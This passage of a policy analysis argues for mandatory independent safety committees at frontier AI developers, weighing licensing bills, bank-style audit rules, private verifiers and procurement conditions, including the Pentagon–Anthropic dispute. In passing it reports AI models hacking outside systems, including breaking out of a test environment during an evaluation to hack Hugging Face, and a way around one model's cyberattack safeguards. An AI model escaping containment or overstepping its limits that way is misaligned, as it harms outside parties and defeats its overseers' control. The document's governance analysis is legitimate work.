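The committee's powers also did not prevent a serious lapse. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee can halt a release only if someone tells it about the danger, and executives who dismiss a warning are unlikely to pass it on. Rule 10A-3 addresses this problem in accounting by giving employees a confidential way to raise concerns with the audit committee, and a safety committee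 mandate would need an equivalent.

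## Licensing as the enforcer

Congress could require developers to hold a licence to train or release frontier models, and make an independent safety committee a condition of that licence. A licensing body would then enforce that condition, as stock exchanges enforce the audit committee mandate. It could refuse a licence to a developer without a compliant committee, suspend an existing licence, or attach conditions, such as a deadline for replacing a conflicted member. The requirement would also cover OpenAI and any other developer that never lists its shares.

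### Audit committees at banks

Banking has the closest precedent. After well over a thousand American banks and savings institutions failed in the 1980s, Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act in December 1991. It required larger insured banks to have independent audit committees, whether or not their shares were listed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, wrote the details into Part 363 of its rules in 1993.

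The Act exempts banks with less than $150 million in assets and lets the FDIC raise that threshold. For years the FDIC set it at $500 million. In January 2026 it doubled the threshold to $1 billion, which exempted several hundred more banks. A bank with between $1 billion and $5 billion in assets now needs an audit committee of outside directors, most of them independent of management. At $5 billion and above, all the committee's members must be independent, and larger banks face some further requirements.

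| Point | Rule 10A-3 | Part 363 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Listed issuers, with some exemptions | Insured banks with at least $1 billion in assets |
| Independent members | All, after any phase-in | A majority from $1 billion, all from $5 billion |
| Consulting work | Any fee disqualifies a current member | Guidelines count work in the past three years against independence |
| Large shareholdings | Safe harbour up to 10 percent; above that, the company works out whether the member controls it | From 10 percent, the board decides and records whether the holding would affect the member's judgment |
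| Customers | No specific bar | No large customers on the committee above $5 billion |
| Expertise | None required | Banking or financial management experience above $5 billion |
| Individual waivers | None | Supervisors may accept fewer independent members at a bank under $5 billion that cannot recruit them |
| How the enforcer finds a breach | Company notices and public filings | Yearly reports and visits by examiners |
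| Penalties | Delisting after a cure period | Orders, fines, removal of directors and, at the extreme, loss of deposit insurance |

The bar on large customers excludes some people whom Rule 10A-3 would allow. It covers people and firms whose departure would seriously hurt the bank, because a director in that position can put pressure on management and may want favours from it. A licensing law could apply the same idea to any supplier or customer whose loss would seriously hurt a developer. An executive of the developer's main cloud computing supplier could pass Rule 10A-3's tests but would be ineligible for the safety committee under such a law.

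Bank supervisors also have a wider range of penalties than an exchange. They usually start with a criticism in a confidential examination report. If the bank does nothing, they can order it to comply, fine it or remove a director. The statute sets fines of up to $5,000 a day for ordinary violations and, for the worst, up to $1 million a day or 1 percent of the bank's assets, whichever is less. Inflation adjustments have since more than doubled the dollar amounts. Ending a bank's deposit insurance takes at least 30 days' notice and a hearing, and existing deposits stay insured for at least six months afterwards, so depositors have time to move their money. Shareholders, by contrast, take most of their loss when an exchange suspends trading.

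Examiners can see what a committee does, but they may not act on what they see. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had a Nasdaq-listed parent and was far above the Part 363 thresholds. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Most of the findings concerned risk management rather than the audit committee, but a licensing body for AI developers could hesitate in the same way.

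### Three bills in Congress

Three federal bills would let the Commerce Department stop a dangerous model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to his press release on Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, then a discussion draft. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and five colleagues from both parties first sponsored in July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

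| | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Revised FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| What a developer needs before release | Government approval | Models that meet government safety standards | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
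| Sponsors | Democrat | Both parties | Democrat |
| Effect on stronger state laws | Leaves them in force | Leaves them in force | Leaves them in force |

MONITOR is the only one of the three that creates a full licensing system. SAFE AI reaches further into a developer's work, because its evaluators would test models before the company used them internally. It would also let the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs defends the bill by saying that "no industry gets to police itself", although Congress asked the securities industry to do roughly that in 1934.

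Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three, but they see its timetable as the biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, or in September 2028 if that happened in March 2027. Sarbanes-Oxley took 15 months to produce approved listing standards at the two main exchanges, so the wait is not unusual for new regulation. However, a developer can release several generations of models in 18 months.

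All three bills are at an early stage, and any that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 must be reintroduced. Senate leaders have also been negotiating another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report that this bill would give developers a duty to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block some releases, subject to challenge in federal court. Unlike the other three, it would override state AI laws.

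### No bill requires a safety committee

The July text of the FRONTIER Act describes its enforcement system in the most detail, but it does not require a board committee. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must cover the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company follows it. A yearly audit must also assess whether the company has given senior staff enough authority to carry out the framework. A developer could meet both requirements with a safety executive who reports to the chief executive. Neither Jacobs's announcement of SAFE AI nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions a board committee in the other two bills.

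A regulator might try to add the committee itself. Under the July text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must set minimum requirements for the frameworks, including their governance practices, and she could argue that an independent committee is one such practice. But the SEC lost its case over shareholder voting rights in 1990 because it had read a general purpose as permission to regulate company boards, and a developer would argue that she had done the same. Congress would do better to write the committee into the statute, as it did for banks in 1991 and listed companies in 2002.

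Under the July text, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts. Congress could require the statement to also name the members of the safety committee and certify their independence. That would create a simple licence, because a developer without a committee could not lawfully file the statement it needs to operate.

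The specific penalty for operating without the statement is only $10,000 a day. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every five seconds. The more serious threat is that the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance. Even so, a committee requirement attached to this filing would need a much larger fine.

The size thresholds also need attention. A developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not qualify, although a company that keeps its best models for internal use may need a safety committee more than most. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The FDIC's decision in January shows how readily a regulator can narrow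 a rule by raising its thresholds.

### What the government already reviews

The Trump administration reviews some models before release without a licensing law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government early access to certain frontier models. The final order allows 30 days for this, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The Brennan Center says the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share responsibility for setting up the classified tests.

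The order states that it creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, so a developer that refuses access breaks no law. But the government has other ways to pressure a developer that refuses. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

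The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. The term fairly describes its effect on developers, who now have good reason to get the government's agreement before a release. The arrangement resembles the SEC's approach in 1977, when a letter from its chairman was enough to get the NYSE to adopt an audit committee standard.

The legal basis for licensing is less secure than its practical power. Export control law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so it can reach an American company's American users, but it was not designed for deciding whether a model is safe. In August, senators asked the administration which legal authorities it meant to use and which officials would decide (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The export control statute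 also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual federal rules on hearings and court review, so a developer whose model the Commerce Department wants to restrict has fewer procedural rights than a company that Nasdaq wants to delist over its audit committee.

None of this lets the government require a safety committee. Officials could informally ask for one in exchange for smooth dealings, but a developer would not know what counted as compliance, and the next administration could drop the request.

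### Private verifiers

MONITOR and FRONTIER would delegate much of the inspection to independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to assess AI developers. The July FRONTIER text requires the largest developers to hire one. A developer is in this group if, over three years, it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

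To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. It can then demand a developer's unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. At least every six months, it reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so that the developer cannot negotiate over the findings first. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether the fixes are adequate. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. These rules also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

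Verifiers resemble exchanges because both are private bodies that the government authorises to check other private firms. The July text would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, much as courts protect exchanges from damages claims over their regulatory work. But unlike an exchange, which controls a company's listing, a verifier controls nothing the developer needs. Under the July text, a developer could release a model after a bad report unless the Secretary or a court intervened. Verifiers are therefore closer to outside auditors, which AI developers have lacked.

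Supporters of the model think the government cannot simply do the testing itself. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that adequate tests don't exist yet and that a market for verification would pay people to invent them. It points out that the best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on the access developers choose to give them. The argument about access is strong, but a law could give government evaluators the same access, as SAFE AI does.

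The weak point is that the July text lets developers hire their own verifiers, so management could pick the verifier with the least demanding plan and replace it after a harsh report. Losing one developer could cost a verifier a large part of its income, because perhaps half a dozen are large enough to need one, whereas an exchange has thousands of listed companies and can afford to lose one. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has approved turn out not to be adequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended the right fix. That helps, but usually only after something has gone wrong. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes a further safeguard, a yearly report by the Government Accountability Office on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry.

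A safety committee could help with this problem if a licensing law gave it the same powers over the verifier that an audit committee has over the auditor, and required the two to meet without management. The verifier could then report whether the committee had read its findings before approving a release, which an exchange could not learn from documents alone.

### How a licence compares with a listing

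Of the six questions for judging a substitute enforcer, licensing does best on those where exchanges do worst. Every developer that wants to release a model lawfully in the United States would need the licence, and private investment could not replace it. A developer could move abroad or serve only foreign customers, but few would give up the American market to avoid appointing some independent directors. Models with published weights are harder to control, since people can download them from a foreign site whatever the developer's legal position.

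A licensing body can also see more, because examiners or verifiers with access to staff and records could check whether a committee gets bad news and acts on it. Their access, like the committee's authority, should begin before a model is released, so the licence has to cover training and internal testing. Roll Call reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment during an internal evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

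A licensing agency earns no listing fees from a developer, so it has less financial reason than an exchange to be lenient. Its threat is also more believable, because refusing to license one new model would not affect the company's existing business or its shareholders' ability to trade, and the refusal would end when the company complied. Suppose, as before, that a serious safety committee would cost a developer $2 billion. If the new model would earn $1 billion a month, a three-month refusal would cost $3 billion, and the developer would comply if it thought the chance of that refusal was above two thirds. A chance above one third would be enough if the refusal lasted six months.

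The range of penalties depends on how Congress writes the law. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the July FRONTIER text would let the government see a lot but act only on large events. An emergency order requires an imminent catastrophic risk, which a committee vacancy will rarely pose. For lesser breaches, the text provides for court orders and fines of up to $1 million a day, about half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue. It has no equivalent of a licence suspension between these penalties and an emergency order.

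The Commerce Department would be harder to supervise than the exchanges, which answer to the SEC, because no agency would oversee it. Courts could review its refusals, but a developer will rarely sue over a licence it got too easily, and members of the public may have no right to sue. Only Congress and its auditors would be left to catch a licence that the department should have refused.

### Capture, delay and new competitors

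Regulated companies often come to influence the agency that regulates them, which economists call capture. AI developers are rich and employ most of the experts an agency would want to hire. They are also trying to shape future law. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published the draft in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than FRONTIER and would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

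Regulatory capture threatens some licence conditions more than others. Under the July text, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, and an official friendly to developers could find that almost any model passes. A missing committee member would be much harder to excuse, which is a good reason to put the committee's basic requirements into the statute, even if the agency sets the technical standards for models.

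The effect of a delay depends on the same distinction. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI before release, notes that CAISI could not block a model and that a developer could release it if the tests ran past a deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to test every frontier model on time. That capacity is a concern, since the administration has cut a third of CISA's staff, according to the Brennan Center. But developers would have a fair complaint if an overloaded agency could hold up every release by doing nothing.

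A licence that depends on the safety committee can avoid most of this by applying to the developer instead of each model. The agency could check the committee once a year and let it approve individual releases in between, just as a bank's supervisor does not approve every loan. To check the committee, the agency would need lawyers more than AI researchers. It would still need technical staff to judge whether the committee's decisions were reasonable, but a shortage of them would not stop a release.

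Critics of licensing also worry that it protects established companies, which can afford compliance costs that a new competitor cannot. This is a serious argument against requiring expensive tests for every model, but it has little force against requiring a committee. Three independent directors paid $250,000 each would cost $750,000 a year, while a developer at FRONTIER's $1 billion spending threshold spends about $333 million a year on AI. Smaller developers would be exempt. Finding qualified directors may be harder than paying them, because few people both understand frontier models and have no financial tie to a company that makes them.

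### Refusals for political reasons

The most serious risk is that officials will punish a company, or extract something from it, by refusing a licence. In a similar dispute, Anthropic declined to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security", as The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) recounts. An official who could also withhold permission to release a model would have far more power in such a dispute. Exchanges pose less of this risk because they are private companies with shareholders and have less to gain from a politician's quarrel.

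The July FRONTIER text requires the Secretary to give written reasons for a final order, publish them and notify Congress. At a hearing, the Secretary must show that the evidence supports the order. The bill also makes its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

These protections have gaps. An official could cite a different ground, such as espionage, and use export controls instead. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary view of the facts, and for up to 45 days no court can review it except on constitutional grounds. Losing its best model for that long could do a developer lasting harm, even if the government later lost. The Secretary also chooses the officer who conducts the hearing, whereas Nasdaq's hearing panels consist of people with no ties to the exchange.

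For a committee requirement, Congress could leave officials much less discretion. The law could require the agency to grant the licence within, say, 30 days if the developer files proof of a compliant committee, and treat the licence as granted if the agency doesn't respond by then. A court could quickly decide whether a refusal was justified, since the dispute would be about a director's fees and employment rather than what a model might do. Officials could still quibble over a director's independence, so the tests would have to be as specific as those in Rule 10A-3. Emergency powers over dangerous models would need to be kept separate and have their own safeguards.

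### When a model is already in use

A cure period is simple if the developer has not yet released the model, because the agency can wait until the committee is in order. Switching off a deployed model would hurt customers who did nothing wrong, just as delisting hurts shareholders. A defective committee is usually no reason to think that a model it properly approved last year has become dangerous. The penalty should therefore apply first to new releases.

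The bills contain some provisions that would be useful in a procedure. Under the July FRONTIER text, an emergency order can apply only to certain users, purposes or ways of reaching a model. The order must state what would end it and, if the developer could fix the problem, how. The Secretary must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their AI systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The bill would fine a developer up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order.

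The table shows how a cure period could work if a member of a three-person safety committee started earning fees from the developer. The periods are illustrative.

| Time after the developer learns of the breach | New models and major changes | Models already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | The conflicted member stops voting; the other two can approve releases if they agree | No change |
| 60 days | No releases or new training runs until the committee is complete | No change |
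| 120 days | As above, with daily fines | No new customers |
| 180 days, after a hearing | As above | Phased suspension, with extra time for hospitals and other essential users |

The developer would have two months to find a replacement before it lost anything, much less than the year Nasdaq can allow. The shorter period is reasonable because the two remaining members could keep approving releases, and a frontier developer can afford an urgent search. If all three members resigned at once, nobody could approve a release, so the freeze should begin immediately. The freeze also has to cover training, because otherwise a developer could keep building better models for its own use while it put off filling the seat.

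The agency should follow a different procedure when it suspects that a model is dangerous. If a developer released the model without the committee's approval, or hid test results from the committee, the agency would have reason to restrict the model at once and let the developer correct the problem afterwards. The July FRONTIER text permits this order when the risk is too imminent for notice.

Partial restrictions also work only if the developer can carry them out, which Anthropic could not do in June. A licence could require developers to show in advance that they can block a particular use or group of customers without closing the whole service. That would not help once a developer has published a model's weights, so the committee has to approve such a model before publication, because a cure period afterwards cannot make up for missing approval.

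## Government procurement as the enforcer

The federal government buys frontier models, and it could refuse to buy from any developer without an independent safety committee. Just as a listing standard binds only companies that want to be listed, this condition would bind only developers that want federal contracts. A developer that refused it could still sell to everyone else.

### How a purchase condition works

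Suppose Congress required a safety committee at every company that sells frontier models to the government, and an agency wanted to buy $50 million worth of access to one. The condition would take effect in four steps:

1. The agency puts a clause describing the committee in its solicitation, the document that invites companies to make offers.
2. Each company certifies in its offer that it has such a committee.
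3. The contracting officer, who has authority to sign for the government, checks the certification against the company's documents or a government database.
4. Once the agency awards the contract, the clause becomes one of its terms, and a developer that lets its committee lapse is in breach.

A company that fails the check doesn't get the contract. If the problem comes to light later, the government has several other remedies.

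| Remedy | When the government can use it | Effect on the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Termination for default | The supplier breaches the contract and, in most cases, fails to correct the breach within a notice period of at least 10 days | Loses the rest of the contract and may owe the extra cost of a replacement |
| Suspension | The government has evidence of serious misconduct and is still investigating | No new contracts from any agency, generally for up to 18 months |
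| Debarment | The supplier committed fraud or a similar offence, or wilfully or repeatedly broke contract terms | No new contracts from any agency, generally for up to three years |
| False Claims Act suit | The supplier knowingly made a false claim for payment | Pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim |

Debarment is the nearest equivalent of delisting, but it harms third parties less. Existing contracts normally continue, and an agency head can make an exception to the debarment for a compelling reason. The company gets notice and a chance to respond.

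The False Claims Act makes the certification enforceable. An employee who knows that the certification is false, for example because the developer's safety committee has never met, can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. However, the Supreme Court held in 2016 that the falsehood must matter to the government's decision to pay. An agency weakens the case if it keeps paying after learning the truth, which it might do if it depends on the developer's model.

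### An ethics programme inside the supplier

Federal contracts already regulate how suppliers organise themselves. The National Law Review explains that the contractor ethics policy in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, becomes binding on a company through clause 52.203-13 in its contract. When the requirement took its current form in 2008, it covered contracts worth more than $5 million and lasting more than 120 days, according to the law firm Cohen Seglias. The dollar threshold has since risen.

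The current Federal Acquisition Regulation clause, *Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2021), requires a supplier to have a written code of conduct within 30 days of the award, and a training programme and a system of internal controls within 90 days. The controls must include periodic reviews, discipline for misconduct and a hotline or similar channel for anonymous or confidential reports. A supplier that finds credible evidence of certain crimes or false claims connected with the contract must report it in writing to the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog. The supplier must also pass the clause on to its larger subcontractors.

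The hotline resembles the complaints procedure in Rule 10A-3, but no independent director has to receive the complaints. The clause requires only that someone "at a sufficiently high level" be responsible for the programme, so an executive who reports to the chief executive could qualify.

A bigger gap for AI is that the training and internal control requirements do not apply when the government buys a commercial product or service. Most frontier models are commercial services, and even a version adapted for government use may count as one. The exemption makes it easier for ordinary companies to sell to the government, but a safety committee clause that copied it would miss most of the purchases it was meant to cover.

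### Outside assessment as a condition of award

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme requires many suppliers to pass an outside assessment before they can win a contract. The Pentagon had previously relied mostly on contractors' own word that they protected its information. It announced CMMC in 2019, redesigned it in 2021 and issued the final purchasing rule in September 2025.

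The programme has three levels. Level 1 covers basic protection, and suppliers assess themselves. Level 2 covers more sensitive but unclassified information. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) explains that a company needs a score of at least 80 percent and must affirm its compliance every year. A company that has not finished the work can get a conditional status and 180 days to close the remaining gaps. This is a kind of cure period, but it is available only to companies that have shown they already meet most of the requirements.

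The U.S. Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) dates the first phase, which consisted mainly of self-assessments, from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 in *Phased Implementation of CMMC Requirements Has Begun!* (2025). The second phase is scheduled to start the next day. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, contracts that need Level 2 then start to require a certificate from an authorised outside assessor, and contracting officers look up each company's status in a Pentagon database. This means the officers do not have to judge a company's cybersecurity themselves.

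Few suppliers were ready. NSF's *Is Your Supply Chain Ready for CMMC Level 2* counted 431 Level 2 certificates in late October 2025, while the Pentagon expected about 80,000 organisations to need one. By June 2026 there were about 1,600, according to PreVeil, which sells compliance software. At that pace, certifying all 80,000 would take about 40 years. Heckmann's *Consultants Warn of Overconfidence as CMMC Phase 2 Deadline Looms* (2026) reported that many companies were approaching the November deadline unprepared.

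The sources give different causes. PreVeil quotes Matt Travis, who heads the programme's accreditation body, as saying that all 105 authorised assessors were busy and some had no openings until the end of the year. ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* calculates that assessors completed 125 certifications in February 2026 but had capacity for 1,496. It attributes the gap to contractors who were not ready for a real assessment and hired the assessors for advice and practice runs. Both accounts could be true, since assessors booked for this other work would be busy but complete few certifications. Both companies sell help with certification, so they have a reason to stress the problem.

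The shortage would matter much less for safety committees, because few developers would need checking. The more relevant lesson is that a developer's own certification of its safety committee would need an outside check. A company that falsely attests to its cybersecurity risks liability under the False Claims Act, as GovEvents' *Tracking the Rollout of CMMC* notes, but the Pentagon still concluded that it needed outside assessments.

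### What agencies now ask of AI suppliers

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, requires testing and human oversight where a system could seriously affect people's rights or safety. M-25-22, on purchasing, tells agencies to avoid depending on one supplier and to stop suppliers from using the government's non-public data to train public models without consent.

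A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, carries out an executive order against what President Trump called "woke AI". Contracts for large language models must require the models to give truthful answers and remain ideologically neutral, and agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures. Under the order, if an agency ends a contract because the supplier still does not comply after a reasonable period, it can charge the supplier for removing the model.

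In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

The purchasing rules cover the product, the data and the terms of use, and let the developer decide who approves a release. None of the rules concerns the supplier's board. M-25-21 requires governance boards, but they consist of the agencies' own officials.

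An administration could try to add a safety committee requirement without Congress, since a 1949 statute lets the President set purchasing policy to promote economy and efficiency. But several appeals courts refused to read that statute as allowing a Covid-19 vaccine mandate for contractors' staff. A developer would also raise the objection that defeated the SEC's shareholder voting rule in 1990. The government could respectably argue that a safety committee makes the product it buys more reliable, but a new statute would be a safer legal basis for the requirement.

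### How much revenue is at stake

Government contracts reportedly bring in about 20 percent of SpaceX's revenue. Losing them would hurt the company, but most of the money pays for rockets and satellites, not for xAI's models, and the government needs the rockets. During a public quarrel with SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the contracts but did not follow through. A threat to cancel them over a vacancy on a safety committee would be even less credible.

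Other developers depend much less on direct sales to the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and its agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI have the same ceiling. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in $200 million in little more than a day. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1 per agency. The low price suggests that it wanted the users and the endorsement more than the revenue.

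If a serious committee would cost a developer $2 billion, as in the earlier examples, even the certain loss of a $200 million agreement would at most lead it to set up a committee in name only.

An AI developer could lose much more revenue if the government's other suppliers also stopped buying from it. Anthropic told a court in 2026 that losing all its business with federal agencies and defence contractors would cut its revenue for the year by "multiple billions of dollars". This is a litigant's estimate, but the government did not rebut it.

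### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic made that estimate after the Pentagon had used its purchasing power to try to loosen the company's safety restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

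On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that, read literally, this would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive.

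The formal designation of 3 March was much narrower. Anthropic told its customers that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract.

The Pentagon argued in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Michael also wrote that Anthropic had sought a role in approving operations and had become hostile through the press. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions.

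Anthropic replied that the military makes military decisions, but that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written with AI surveillance in mind. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In a public statement, Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. It also gave the court evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

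Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which sent the dispute to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors cut unrelated ties with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that her final order makes the block permanent.

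The D.C. Circuit, which reviews designations under a 2018 law on supply chain security, reached the opposite result in April, when it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order a "resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

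On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, in Federal Times, 2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail.

Lin's finding on retaliation is the more convincing of the two. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is odd if he believed the company might sabotage the military. But the Pentagon had a legitimate reason to avoid a supplier whose terms it rejected, and neither decision stops it from buying elsewhere.

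The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in force under the 2018 law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

### What the dispute says about the lever

Anthropic did not give in, although more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Less than nine months later it listed on Nasdaq at $1.5 trillion. Losing the Pentagon as a customer was not enough to make a frontier developer abandon a policy it cared about. This was only a partial test, because Lin's March order suspended the broadest measures before they had taken full effect. Anthropic evidently still takes the danger seriously, since it warns in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation,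 as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports.

The dispute also shows how reluctant a buyer can be to lose a product it needs. Trump and Hegseth ordered a break with Anthropic but allowed up to six months to phase Claude out. Before calling the model a security risk, Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply it. In April White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to use it. An agency that wants the best available model will be tempted to overlook a defect in the developer's safety committee.

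For a safety committee mandate, the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law may matter more than the outcome of the case. The law defines a supply chain risk partly as the risk that someone will "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its operation. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority required no hostile motive and looked only at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable would now qualify as a risk.

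A safety committee with real authority might be such a restriction. Suppose it approved a model for office work but not for choosing military targets. The Pentagon could say that the committee was denying it a lawful use, and exclude the developer for having the kind of oversight that a purchase condition would require. The Pentagon's argument would be weaker if the committee had declined to release a new model, because the Pentagon would not yet have a system that anyone could disrupt. Congress could settle the matter by stating that a good-faith decision of a required safety committee is not a supply chain risk.

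### Where a purchase condition would work

Procurement does poorly on two of the six questions for a substitute enforcer, and those two are the hardest for Congress to fix. Apart from SpaceX, the leading developers have enough private customers to manage without federal sales. A procurement condition would reach OpenAI while it is unlisted, but only as long as OpenAI wanted government contracts.

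Procurement does better at detecting breaches. A contract can give the government access to documents and staff, as the ethics clause does during investigations, and the Pentagon already evaluates each Claude model before approving it for use. Unlike the exchanges, procurement would also give rival developers a reason to check one another's committees, because a company that loses a federal contract can challenge the award before the Government Accountability Office.

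The remedies are also well graduated, and suppliers normally get notice and a hearing before debarment. The Anthropic case shows that officials can bypass those protections by calling the supplier a security risk. Inspectors general and the courts supervise the agencies, but neither can easily make an agency stop buying something it wants. Congress could require an agency that buys from a developer without a compliant committee to sign a waiver explaining why and send Congress a copy. The agency could still get a model it urgently needed, but the breach would be on record.

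Congress could also put more of a developer's revenue at stake by extending the requirement to the models that contractors use themselves. A 2018 statute already bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, even outside their government work. A similar rule for models would force thousands of contractors to choose between federal business and a developer without a safety committee. That would give Congress much of the leverage that Hegseth claimed without legal authority. But contractors would bear much of the cost of switching, even though they have no say over a developer's board.

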